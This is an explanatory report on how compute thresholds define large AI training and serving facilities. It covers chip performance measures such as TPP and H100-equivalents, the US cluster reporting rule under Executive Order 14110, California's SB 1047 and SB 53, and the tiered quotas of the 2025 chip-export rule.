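# Compute thresholds that define large-scale AI training and serving facilities

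## How the size of an AI facility is measured

Compute thresholds for AI facilities are numerical cutoffs that separate large AI data centres from ordinary ones. Governments use them to decide which sites must report to the state, which may receive restricted chips and which qualify for public money. Researchers use them to decide which sites to count.

An AI facility is a building or campus full of AI chips, which are processors for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The chips are used for training and serving. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Serving, or inference, runs the trained model to answer requests. A cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job, and a facility may hold one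 or more clusters.

Rule-makers have defined "large" by number of chips, operations per second, megawatts, and H100-equivalents, a unit based on an NVIDIA chip that went on sale in 2022. Any of these units can describe the same machine. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, at 200,000 chips, 2 × 10^20 operations per second and about 300 megawatts. Converting between units is difficult because the conversion rate depends on choices that the figure alone doesn't show.

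### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. The total number of FLOP measures how much computation has been done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or facility can compute. In the literature, "FLOPS" can mean either, but on a data sheet it means the rate. A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOP/s, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS.

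Thresholds on models use the total, because a training run is a finite piece of work. Thresholds on facilities use the rate. One formula links them:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a real workload achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

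NVIDIA lists the server version of its H100 chip at 1,979 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity. Without it, the peak is half that, about 989 teraFLOPS, or 989 trillion FLOP/s. A facility with 100,000 of these chips therefore peaks at about 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it delivers about 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s and would perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

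Utilisation is the least certain of these numbers. The run to 10^26 FLOP takes 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. Nobody can determine utilisation by inspecting a building or reading a chip's data sheet, which is one reason thresholds generally refer to peak speed. However, peak speed overstates what a facility does in practice, and does so more for a badly run site than for a well-run one.

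### Why one chip has several top speeds

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but lets the chip perform more operations per second. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the listed peak speed.

No single precision is obviously right for a threshold. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in AI training from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, and partly to 8-bit, between 2019 and 2025. A single training run can also mix precisions. According to NVIDIA, a component of the H100 chooses between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation in each layer of the network. Anyone asking how many FLOP/s a facility has must therefore specify the precision.

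Sparsity adds a second ambiguity. Many of the parameters in a neural network can be set to zero with little harm, and some chips can skip the multiplications by zero if the zeros sit in a regular pattern. A chip's sparse figure is its peak speed with this trick, and its dense figure is its peak speed without it. NVIDIA (2024) printed the sparse figures in an H100 data sheet, with a footnote explaining that the dense ones are half as high. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) argues against relying on sparse figures because sparsity tends to make a network less accurate and requires extra training effort and more complex hardware and software. Qualcomm has a stake in the matter, since it sells chips and usually advertises dense figures, but Pilz and colleagues and the US export-control authorities also chose the dense figure.

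Numerical precision and sparsity can each double the stated peak of the same hardware, so together they can quadruple it. A hall of 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 1 × 10^20 operations per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10^20 in dense 8-bit arithmetic and 4 × 10^20 in sparse 8-bit arithmetic.

Halving a sparse figure does not always give the correct dense figure. NVIDIA lists its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer chips, at 1,440 petaFLOPS for sparse 4-bit arithmetic and 1,080 for dense. Halving the sparse figure would give 720, which is a third below the listed dense speed.

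The US government has a formula that deals with both problems at the level of the chip. It appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

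MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets by convention count this as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. TPP is therefore the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The rule uses the dense speed and, where a chip supports several precisions, the one that gives the highest TPP.

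TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, which removes most of the advantage of low precision. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and its TPP is about 15,800 in both cases. The correction works as long as speed doubles each time the bit length halves, but the GB300 speeds up by more than that at 4 bits. NVIDIA's rack figures imply a dense peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second per chip at 16 bits, for a TPP of 40,000. At 4 bits the peak is 15,000 trillion, six times as high rather than four, so the TPP is 60,000.

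### Memory and the network between chips

The measures so far cover only arithmetic. A chip also needs memory to store the model, and it must fetch numbers from that memory before it can multiply them.

Memory capacity is the amount of data a chip's attached memory can hold, and it helps determine how many chips a model needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 278 usable gigabytes for each chip in that newer rack. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data move between that memory and the processor. It is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for a GB300 chip. When a model is answering requests, bandwidth often limits a chip before arithmetic speed does, so two facilities with equal FLOP/s can serve very different numbers of users.

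Measuring a facility in FLOP/s leaves out differences in memory. According to Pilz and colleagues, for example, Colossus probably contained 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The two chips have the same FLOP/s, but the H200 has more and faster memory.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) restricts case-by-case review of exports to China to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits. Applicants must also state each chip's memory capacity, peak power consumption and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with everything outside its package), but the rule sets no limits on these.

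The network matters because the thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. Inside a GB300 rack, NVIDIA's own links give each chip about 1.8 terabytes per second, or 0.9 in each direction. For traffic beyond the rack, each chip has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, which is 0.1 terabytes per second in each direction, roughly a ninth of the speed inside. If the connections are slower still, or if the chips are in separate towns, a facility can have a very high total of FLOP/s but be unable to use it efficiently on one model.

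A definition can account for the network by requiring a single site or a minimum network speed. Pilz and colleagues, who count "AI supercomputers", require the system to stand on one contiguous campus. TPP describes a single chip, so the total TPP of every chip in a country does not show whether any two of them are connected.

### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure a facility, but counts from different years are hard to compare because chips get faster. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, so 10,000 chips in such a system provided far more computing power at the end of that period than at the start. The usual solution is to express a facility's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

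The unit is meaningful only when the performance measure used for the comparison is specified. The table compares one GB300 chip with one H100 and applies each ratio to a hall of 20,000 GB300 chips. The ratios for 16-bit speed and TPP follow from NVIDIA's specifications. The index, which combines speeds at several precisions with memory bandwidth, comes from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, is using those terms to choose operators for "AI gigafactories", the EU's largest class of publicly supported facility.

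| Yardstick | H100 | GB300 chip | GB300 in H100s | 20,000 GB300 chips in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit dense | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 2,500 trillion FLOP/s | 2.5 | 51,000 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 76,000 |
| EU index | 1.00 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 91,000 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 278 GB | 3.5 | 70,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 | 48,000 |
| Maximum chip power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 2.0 | 40,000 |

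These differences can determine whether a facility meets a threshold. A full-scale EU gigafactory needs at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. The hall of 20,000 chips is well above that minimum by the EU's own index, but it would be only just above it by TPP and a third below it in 16-bit arithmetic.

A facility's measured size also depends on which product its chips are sold as. EuroHPC JU scores a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at 4.55 H100-equivalents and a single B300, a chip of the same generation, at 3.02. An operator with 20,000 single B300s would have about 60,000 H100-equivalents by this index.

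The measures also differ in how much a facility grows when its chips are upgraded. NVIDIA lists the same 16-bit speed for a rack of GB300s as for a rack of their predecessor, the GB200. According to SemiAnalysis, the improvement is in 4-bit arithmetic and memory. Replacing every GB200 with a GB300 would leave a facility's size unchanged in 16-bit H100-equivalents, but increase it by 50% when measured by TPP and 32% by the EU's index.

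Some measures give extreme H100 equivalents. The GB300 is worth about a twelfth of an H100 in 8-bit integer arithmetic, an older format for serving models, because it has very little hardware for it. By contrast, NVIDIA advertises a 50-fold gain in "AI factory output" over the H100's generation. This projection multiplies a tenfold gain in speed for each user by a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt, and it assumes that the new chips use 4-bit arithmetic and the old ones 8-bit. It does not measure how many H100s a chip replaces.

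A ratio of 2.5 H100s per GB300 is the most defensible for training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, since the GB300's dense 8-bit peak is also about 2.5 times the H100's. Higher ratios make more sense for serving models in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support natively. A facility that does both has no single correct size in H100s, and a figure given without the basis for comparison could be off by nearly a factor of two.

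A megawatt is the same at any numerical precision, but converting it into chips or computation depends on what the power figure covers and how efficient the hardware is. The figure might refer to the chips, to the IT load (the power available to computing equipment) or to the whole site. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, while Colossus needed about 1,500 watts per chip once its other equipment and cooling are included. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems delivered 1.34 times as much computation per watt each year, so the same number of megawatts supports steadily more computation.

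### Why rules target facilities as well as models

The best-known compute thresholds in AI policy apply to models. They are 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also set a threshold for facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives it as 10^20 operations per second together with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order's inclusion of both model and facility thresholds shows that its drafters thought neither kind could replace the other.

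Part of the reason is that facilities are easier to observe. According to Ansari, compute is an appealing target for regulation because authorities can detect it, deny people access to it, and count it. These properties are more obvious in a building than in a training run. Colossus drew as much power as 250,000 households, which is hard to hide from a grid operator, and a large site also gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. A run's FLOP total, by contrast, is in the developer's records, and Ansari points out that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check the totals that developers report.

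An inspector could use a power meter to establish that a large computing site exists, but could not tell from the meter alone whether the site was training AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

A facility can also be measured earlier than a training run. The chips must be installed and running before training can begin, whereas the FLOP total is final only when the run ends. A developer can forecast the total, but the regulator would then have to trust the developer's forecast. With a threshold for facilities, regulators can find out in advance what someone could train.

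Training compute is a one-off total that does not depend on how many people later use the model. The machines that serve those users are also AI facilities, and they are often the same machines that trained the model. EuroHPC JU accordingly requires a gigafactory to handle the whole life of a very large model, from development to large-scale inference.

The time formula shows that facility thresholds and model thresholds correspond only loosely. In a year, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train a dozen models at 10^26 FLOP or about 125 at 10^25, though a facility used only for serving would train none. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and 1,000 reach it in under ten months. A facility threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would exclude both of these smaller clusters, so a developer willing to wait can train a model that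 exceeds a 10^25 FLOP threshold without using a facility large enough to be covered.

### What the thresholds are for

Some thresholds trigger a reporting duty or a restriction, as the facility threshold in Executive Order 14110 did and the export limits on TPP and memory bandwidth do for single chips. Others determine eligibility for support. In the EU, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), which is open for medium-scale projects until 4 February 2027, excludes any consortium without a credible plan to reach the minimum size. Thresholds can also serve statistics, in which case a facility that crosses one is only added to a dataset.

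The purpose of a measurement affects which errors matter and who has a motive to make them. A company with a duty to report gains from looking small, so it will prefer to report its capacity in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic, and as several modest clusters rather than one large one. Bidders for public money have the opposite motive. To head off disputes, EuroHPC JU published its index in advance, and anyone who submits a tender gives up the right to contest the method. EuroHPC JU also describes the H100 purely as a unit of account and expects bidders to install the latest chips.

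Statisticians worry that a fixed threshold will become outdated, so Pilz and colleagues use one that moves. Their dataset includes a system if, when it first became operational, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at that time. When Colossus was the leading system, the threshold was equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, and it rises with every new record. This works for a dataset but would be awkward as the basis for a legal duty, because a company planning a data centre would have to guess how large its biggest rival's would be.

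## The US reporting rule for clusters of 10^20 operations per second

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. Companies developing the most powerful AI models had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This second duty applied to any individual or organisation, whether or not they were training a model.

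The Secretary was to define the technical conditions for both duties, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until then, the duty to report clusters covered any set of machines that was in a single data centre, was connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

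### The three tests

Under the order, machines counted as a cluster only if they were "physically co-located in a single datacenter". This kept the government from counting all of a company's chips across the country as one cluster. It is unclear from the clause whether several buildings on one campus count as a single data centre, which matters because the largest sites have several halls.

The network test required the machines to be "transitively connected", meaning that data could pass between any two of them, either directly or through other machines. The test's threshold of 100 gigabits per second is low for AI hardware. Each GB300 chip has eight times that speed for traffic beyond its rack. The test therefore excluded halls of servers with slower connections, but made little difference to purpose-built AI clusters.

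The third test was peak speed. The phrase "for training AI" most naturally describes what the machines could do, so a cluster that only served users would still count if it could also train AI.

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^20, but the figure is consistent with its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model within about a month.

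The same definition appears in a clause on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Secretary set other criteria, a foreign customer's training run counted as a potential cyber threat only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met all three tests.

### Converting 10^20 into chips

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second at the chip's dense 16-bit peak, so a cluster of exactly 100,000 falls just short. In 8-bit arithmetic, about 51,000 are enough.

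The order did not specify a numerical precision. Someone with 60,000 H100s could therefore use 16-bit figures, calculate a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and conclude that there was nothing to report, while an official using 8-bit figures would get 1.19 × 10^20 for the same cluster. There is some support for both calculations in the order's wording, since "theoretical maximum" suggests the highest speed the hardware can reach, which favours 8-bit, and "for training AI" suggests the arithmetic that developers use for training, which in 2023 was mostly 16-bit.

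The order also did not state whether sparse operations counted. Counting sparse 8-bit operations would have cut the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold to about 25,000, a quarter of the 16-bit figure. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal excluded sparse figures but did not specify a precision.

| Arithmetic | H100s needed for 10^20 | GB300 chips needed for 10^20 | Treatment in the 2024 proposal |
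|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 101,000 | 40,000 | Possible basis |
| 8-bit, dense | 51,000 | 20,000 | Possible basis |
| 8-bit, sparse | 25,000 | 10,000 | Ruled out |
| 4-bit, dense | No native support | 6,700 | Possible basis if it counts as training |

On newer chips, the ambiguity is larger than a factor of two. In 4-bit arithmetic, 93 racks of GB300s, with 6,700 chips, reach 10^20 operations per second and draw at most about 9.4 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. A cluster of 101,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts at the 1,500 watts per chip that xAI's Colossus required.

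The Commerce Department could have narrowed the gap by using total processing performance (TPP), the measure it already uses for chip exports. A cluster threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would equal 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. Reaching it would take about 101,000 H100s, at either 16 or 8 bits, or about 27,000 GB300s.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security first carried out the order through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing powerful models or planning to, so a company that owned a large cluster but developed no such models might not have received it.

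In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal covered clusters with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity". Under a note in the proposal, each multiply-accumulate step counted as two operations, so a company could not halve its reported speed by counting each step as one.

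Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, pointed out that the proposed network threshold was higher than the order's. The increase made little practical difference because network equipment is commonly sold at 100, 200, 400 and 800 gigabits per second, so it mainly exempted clusters that used 200-gigabit links. The bureau also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, which could have widened the rule's coverage by more than the higher threshold narrowed it. It did not explain either change.

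The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including the foreign branches of American companies, and to anyone located in the United States. The definition did not require a cluster to be in the United States, so an American company building a large cluster abroad would have had to report it.

Reporting would have worked in stages:

1. Each quarter, on 15 January, April, July or October, a company would email the bureau about any qualifying cluster it planned to acquire or develop in the next six months, and about any training run above 10^26 operations. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
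2. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have seven days to answer any requests for clarification and 14 to correct an incomplete filing.
3. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

With the six-month window, the government would have learned about some clusters before they were running. However, the required topics for the follow-up questions concerned models: training activities and their security, ownership of the model's parameters, results of safety tests, and other safety or national security information. They did not specifically include a cluster's location or computing power, which the order had required cluster owners to disclose. The bureau could have asked about these, since the list was not exhaustive, but the regulation did not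 require it to.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to collect information about industries important to national defence. The bureau expected compliance to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development*, a Mayer Brown article reprinted by Mondaq, gives the potential penalty as a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

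### Who was above the line

When Biden signed the order in October 2023, probably no cluster met the test in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. Working backwards at that rate from Colossus's 2 × 10^20 operations per second in March 2025 gives about 5 × 10^19 for the largest system when the order was signed, which is half the threshold. If that system's chips ran twice as fast at 8 bits, it would have been almost exactly at the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

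In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range combines the two thresholds, so it does not show how many companies had a large enough cluster. The range is also surprisingly wide, given that the bureau had sent out a mandatory survey eight months earlier. The bureau named no companies, and the Defense Production Act generally keeps survey answers confidential.

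The number of clusters above 10^20 operations per second today is uncertain because the reporting system that would have counted them never came into operation. At least one, Colossus, had passed the threshold by March 2025. The threshold has also become much easier to reach, since it now takes 40,000 GB300s instead of 101,000 H100s. If the performance of the leading systems continued to double every nine months after March 2025, the largest would reach about 10^21 in December 2026, ten times the threshold.

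### California's duties for cluster operators

California's legislature borrowed the definition for a different purpose in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill defined a computing cluster as machines that "can be used for training artificial intelligence", connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Like the federal proposal, it did not require the machines to be at a single site. It did not specify precision or sparsity.

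Biden's order asked owners to tell the government about their clusters, whereas SB 1047 asked operators to find out about their customers. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which initially meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. An operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
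- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the checks before each use if the customer kept coming back;
- keep the customer's internet addresses and times of access, and hold records of these steps for seven years;
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

An analysis for the California Assembly called these "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking, where institutions must verify their clients' identities. The shutdown duty would also have given the operator a way to stop a training run.

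The bill would have fined operators up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for later ones and up to $10 million in total for related violations. A $50,000 fine is trivial compared with the $100 million cost that made a model subject to the bill, so the $10 million cap would have mattered more to a large cloud company.

A customer willing to wait could have avoided the checks by using a smaller cluster. With 10,000 H100s, which have about a tenth of the threshold capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^26 operations takes a little under ten months at 40% utilisation. The developer would still have had duties under the bill, but the operator would have had none. A slow run is a commercial disadvantage because competitors with larger clusters finish sooner.

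Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which dropped the duties on cluster operators. SB 53 imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The only computing cluster it provides for is CalCompute, a proposed public cloud for research.

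One provision of SB 53 nevertheless supports thresholds on facilities. It directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Outsiders can verify a large cluster more easily than the total compute used to train a model.

### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A later order that month, reproduced in legal notes on CustomsMobile, directed agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. The reporting rule appears never to have become final. An unofficial tracker still lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule whose comment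 period closed on 11 October 2024. It may never have been formally withdrawn either.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could use the act for the same purpose if Congress keeps it in force. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, August 2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Defense Production Act's powers and described a House bill that would extend them to 2031.

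Massachusetts came closest to reviving duties for cluster operators. Senator Barry Finegold filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* in January 2025. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, what appears to be the same bill would impose requirements on operators as well as developers. In October a committee replaced it with a draft modelled on SB 53. The new draft's frontier AI definitions do not include computing clusters, and its reporting duties fall on developers. The committee sent the draft to Senate Ways and Means on 16 October 2025, the last action listed on the Legislature's page for the bill.

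In Congress, the main data-centre reporting bills of 2026 concern electricity, water and local effects. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's bill, would require operators to report their electricity and water use. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would cover every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. At Colossus's power use per chip, 25 megawatts could run about 17,000 H100s, which have about a sixth of the computing power needed to meet the threshold in Biden's order at 16-bit precision. The bill would therefore cover many sites below that threshold, but its reports would not show how much computing power they contained.

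Warner's companion bill on AI models also avoids compute thresholds. King & Spalding say it would cover models that perform well at tasks posing serious risks, and that a federal board would develop the tests. A regulator would then have to evaluate a model before knowing whether the law applied.

Senator Dick Durbin's S. 4213 (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, is another bill on energy and water reporting. Representative LaMonica McIver drafted the *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make developers disclose the location, resource needs and environmental impact of an "AI-focused data center" at least 180 days before committing to build it. The bill covers facilities designed or modified for AI and sets no minimum size, so a small server room could qualify. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center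 reporting* includes state bills that would require detailed figures on water use. None of the federal bills with published definitions uses 10^20 operations per second, although some proposed international agreements do.

### Objections to the cluster definition

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) argued against relying on computing thresholds, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. One concern is that a fixed threshold covers more machines as hardware improves. The order's drafters anticipated this and required regular updates, but when the bureau revised the definition a year later, it changed the network speed and kept the threshold at 10^20 operations per second.

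Whether the threshold should have risen depends on its purpose. If the government wanted to watch only the few largest clusters, the threshold had to rise as they grew. If it wanted to know who could train a model with 10^26 operations in a month, 10^20 remains right however many companies can afford such a cluster. Better training methods could justify lowering it, because they let developers build a more capable model with the same computation. The bureau leaned towards the first aim when it wrote that future updates might limit the number of additional companies affected. Raising the threshold for this reason keeps the paperwork manageable but exempts clusters that were powerful enough to require reporting a few years earlier.

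Critics can also object that the system relied on companies to report their own clusters honestly. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect premises and records and to take sworn testimony, which partly addresses this objection. Inspectors could count chips or compare a company's report with its purchase records. But the proposal included no routine inspections, and inspectors need a reason to visit an unreported site. A $10,000 fine would do little to deter a company that had spent billions of dollars on chips, though possible prison time might deter its executives.

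Self-reporting is weakest where the definition is ambiguous. The company with 60,000 H100s could stay below the threshold without lying by calculating its capacity in 16-bit arithmetic and keeping a record of how it did so. To prevent this, the rule would have to state the precision, since stronger inspection powers would not help.

The order covered only clusters in a single data centre, which left another gap. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have a combined 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but neither would reach the threshold alone. If the links are good enough, a company can split a training run across the sites and use them as one cluster.

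The 2024 proposal would have closed this gap by dropping the single-site requirement, but it risked grouping together sites too far apart to train a model together efficiently. Cloud companies connect their data centres with long-distance fibre that can carry far more than 300 gigabits per second, and the bureau did not define "data center networking". If the term includes those links, a company's entire network of sites could count as one cluster. A minimum speed per chip between sites would have been more informative, because 300 gigabits per second is ample for a few servers but negligible when 60,000 chips share it.

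## US chip-export rules that set tiers by number of chips

The reporting rule would have let the government know where large clusters were, but it did not limit their size. Export controls can limit the size of facilities abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the reporting rule, also decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced AI chips, including chips made outside the United States that depend on certain American technology. A country that can import only 50,000 such chips cannot host a data centre with 100,000 of them, so a limit on shipments also limits how large a facility anyone can build there.

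The bureau adds up the chips it has licensed, so it does not have to define a cluster by testing network speed or deciding what counts as a single site. However, the total does not show whether the chips are connected.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the bureau extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, treated buyers differently according to their location and the location of their parent company's headquarters. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes three tiers of countries:

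- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally import chips without a licence or a numerical limit, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Tier 2 was every country outside the other two tiers. It included India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the EU's 27 members. These countries had quotas.
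- Tier 3 was Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau would normally refuse licences for them, and for their companies' subsidiaries anywhere else.

Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Since TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by bit length, the quota converts into H100s as follows:

one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

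790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The quota covered all chips licensed for the country from the start of 2025, whoever bought them. Once a country had used up its quota, the bureau would refuse further applications. A government that gave the United States formal assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s).

Even the doubled quota was slightly too small for a cluster of 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. But the basic quota was enough to train a very large model, since 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^26 operations in about 59 days. The quota would have slowed such a run but not prevented it. It would have constrained a developer more if they were trying to match the largest American clusters, such as the 200,000-chip Colossus.

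### Higher limits for approved operators

A company could get a much higher limit by becoming a "national validated end user", an operator that the bureau had vetted to run data centres in a particular country. The limit started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. Each validated company had a separate limit in each country, and its chips did not count towards the national quota. Two validated operators could have installed a total of about 640,000 H100s in a country where all other buyers shared a quota of 50,000.

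In return, an operator had to meet detailed security standards, have no ties to the military or intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, and give the bureau a list of its customers. It also had to report the chips at each facility twice a year and explain how it would verify that none had left the country. For example, the bureau suggested measuring how quickly the chips exchanged signals with secure servers nearby, since a long delay could mean that someone had moved them.

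Companies based in Tier 1 could instead apply for a "universal" authorisation, which set limits as percentages of a company's total AI computing power rather than as fixed ceilings. A company could place at most 25% of its total outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. To put 320,000 H100s in one Tier 2 country, a company would have needed the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s worldwide.

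A buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These orders did not count towards the national quota, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The bureau counted orders by ultimate parent company, so a firm could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Thirty unrelated firms could still have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year between them, though no single firm would have had enough for a large cluster.

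| Limit in the 2025 rule | TPP | H100s | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| Country quota with assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| National validated operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| National validated operator, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 71,200 |
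| National validated operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 |

The TPP figures correspond to round numbers of H100s, so the drafters probably started from that chip. A country that wanted to train models in 16-bit arithmetic would have got a third less computing power by filling its quota with 13,200 of the newer GB300s than by filling it with H100s, because the GB300's TPP reflects its exceptional speed at 4 bits.

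### The rule's slow end

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and would replace it. The department said its aim was to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. The law firm analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says industry and American allies had protested against the rule.

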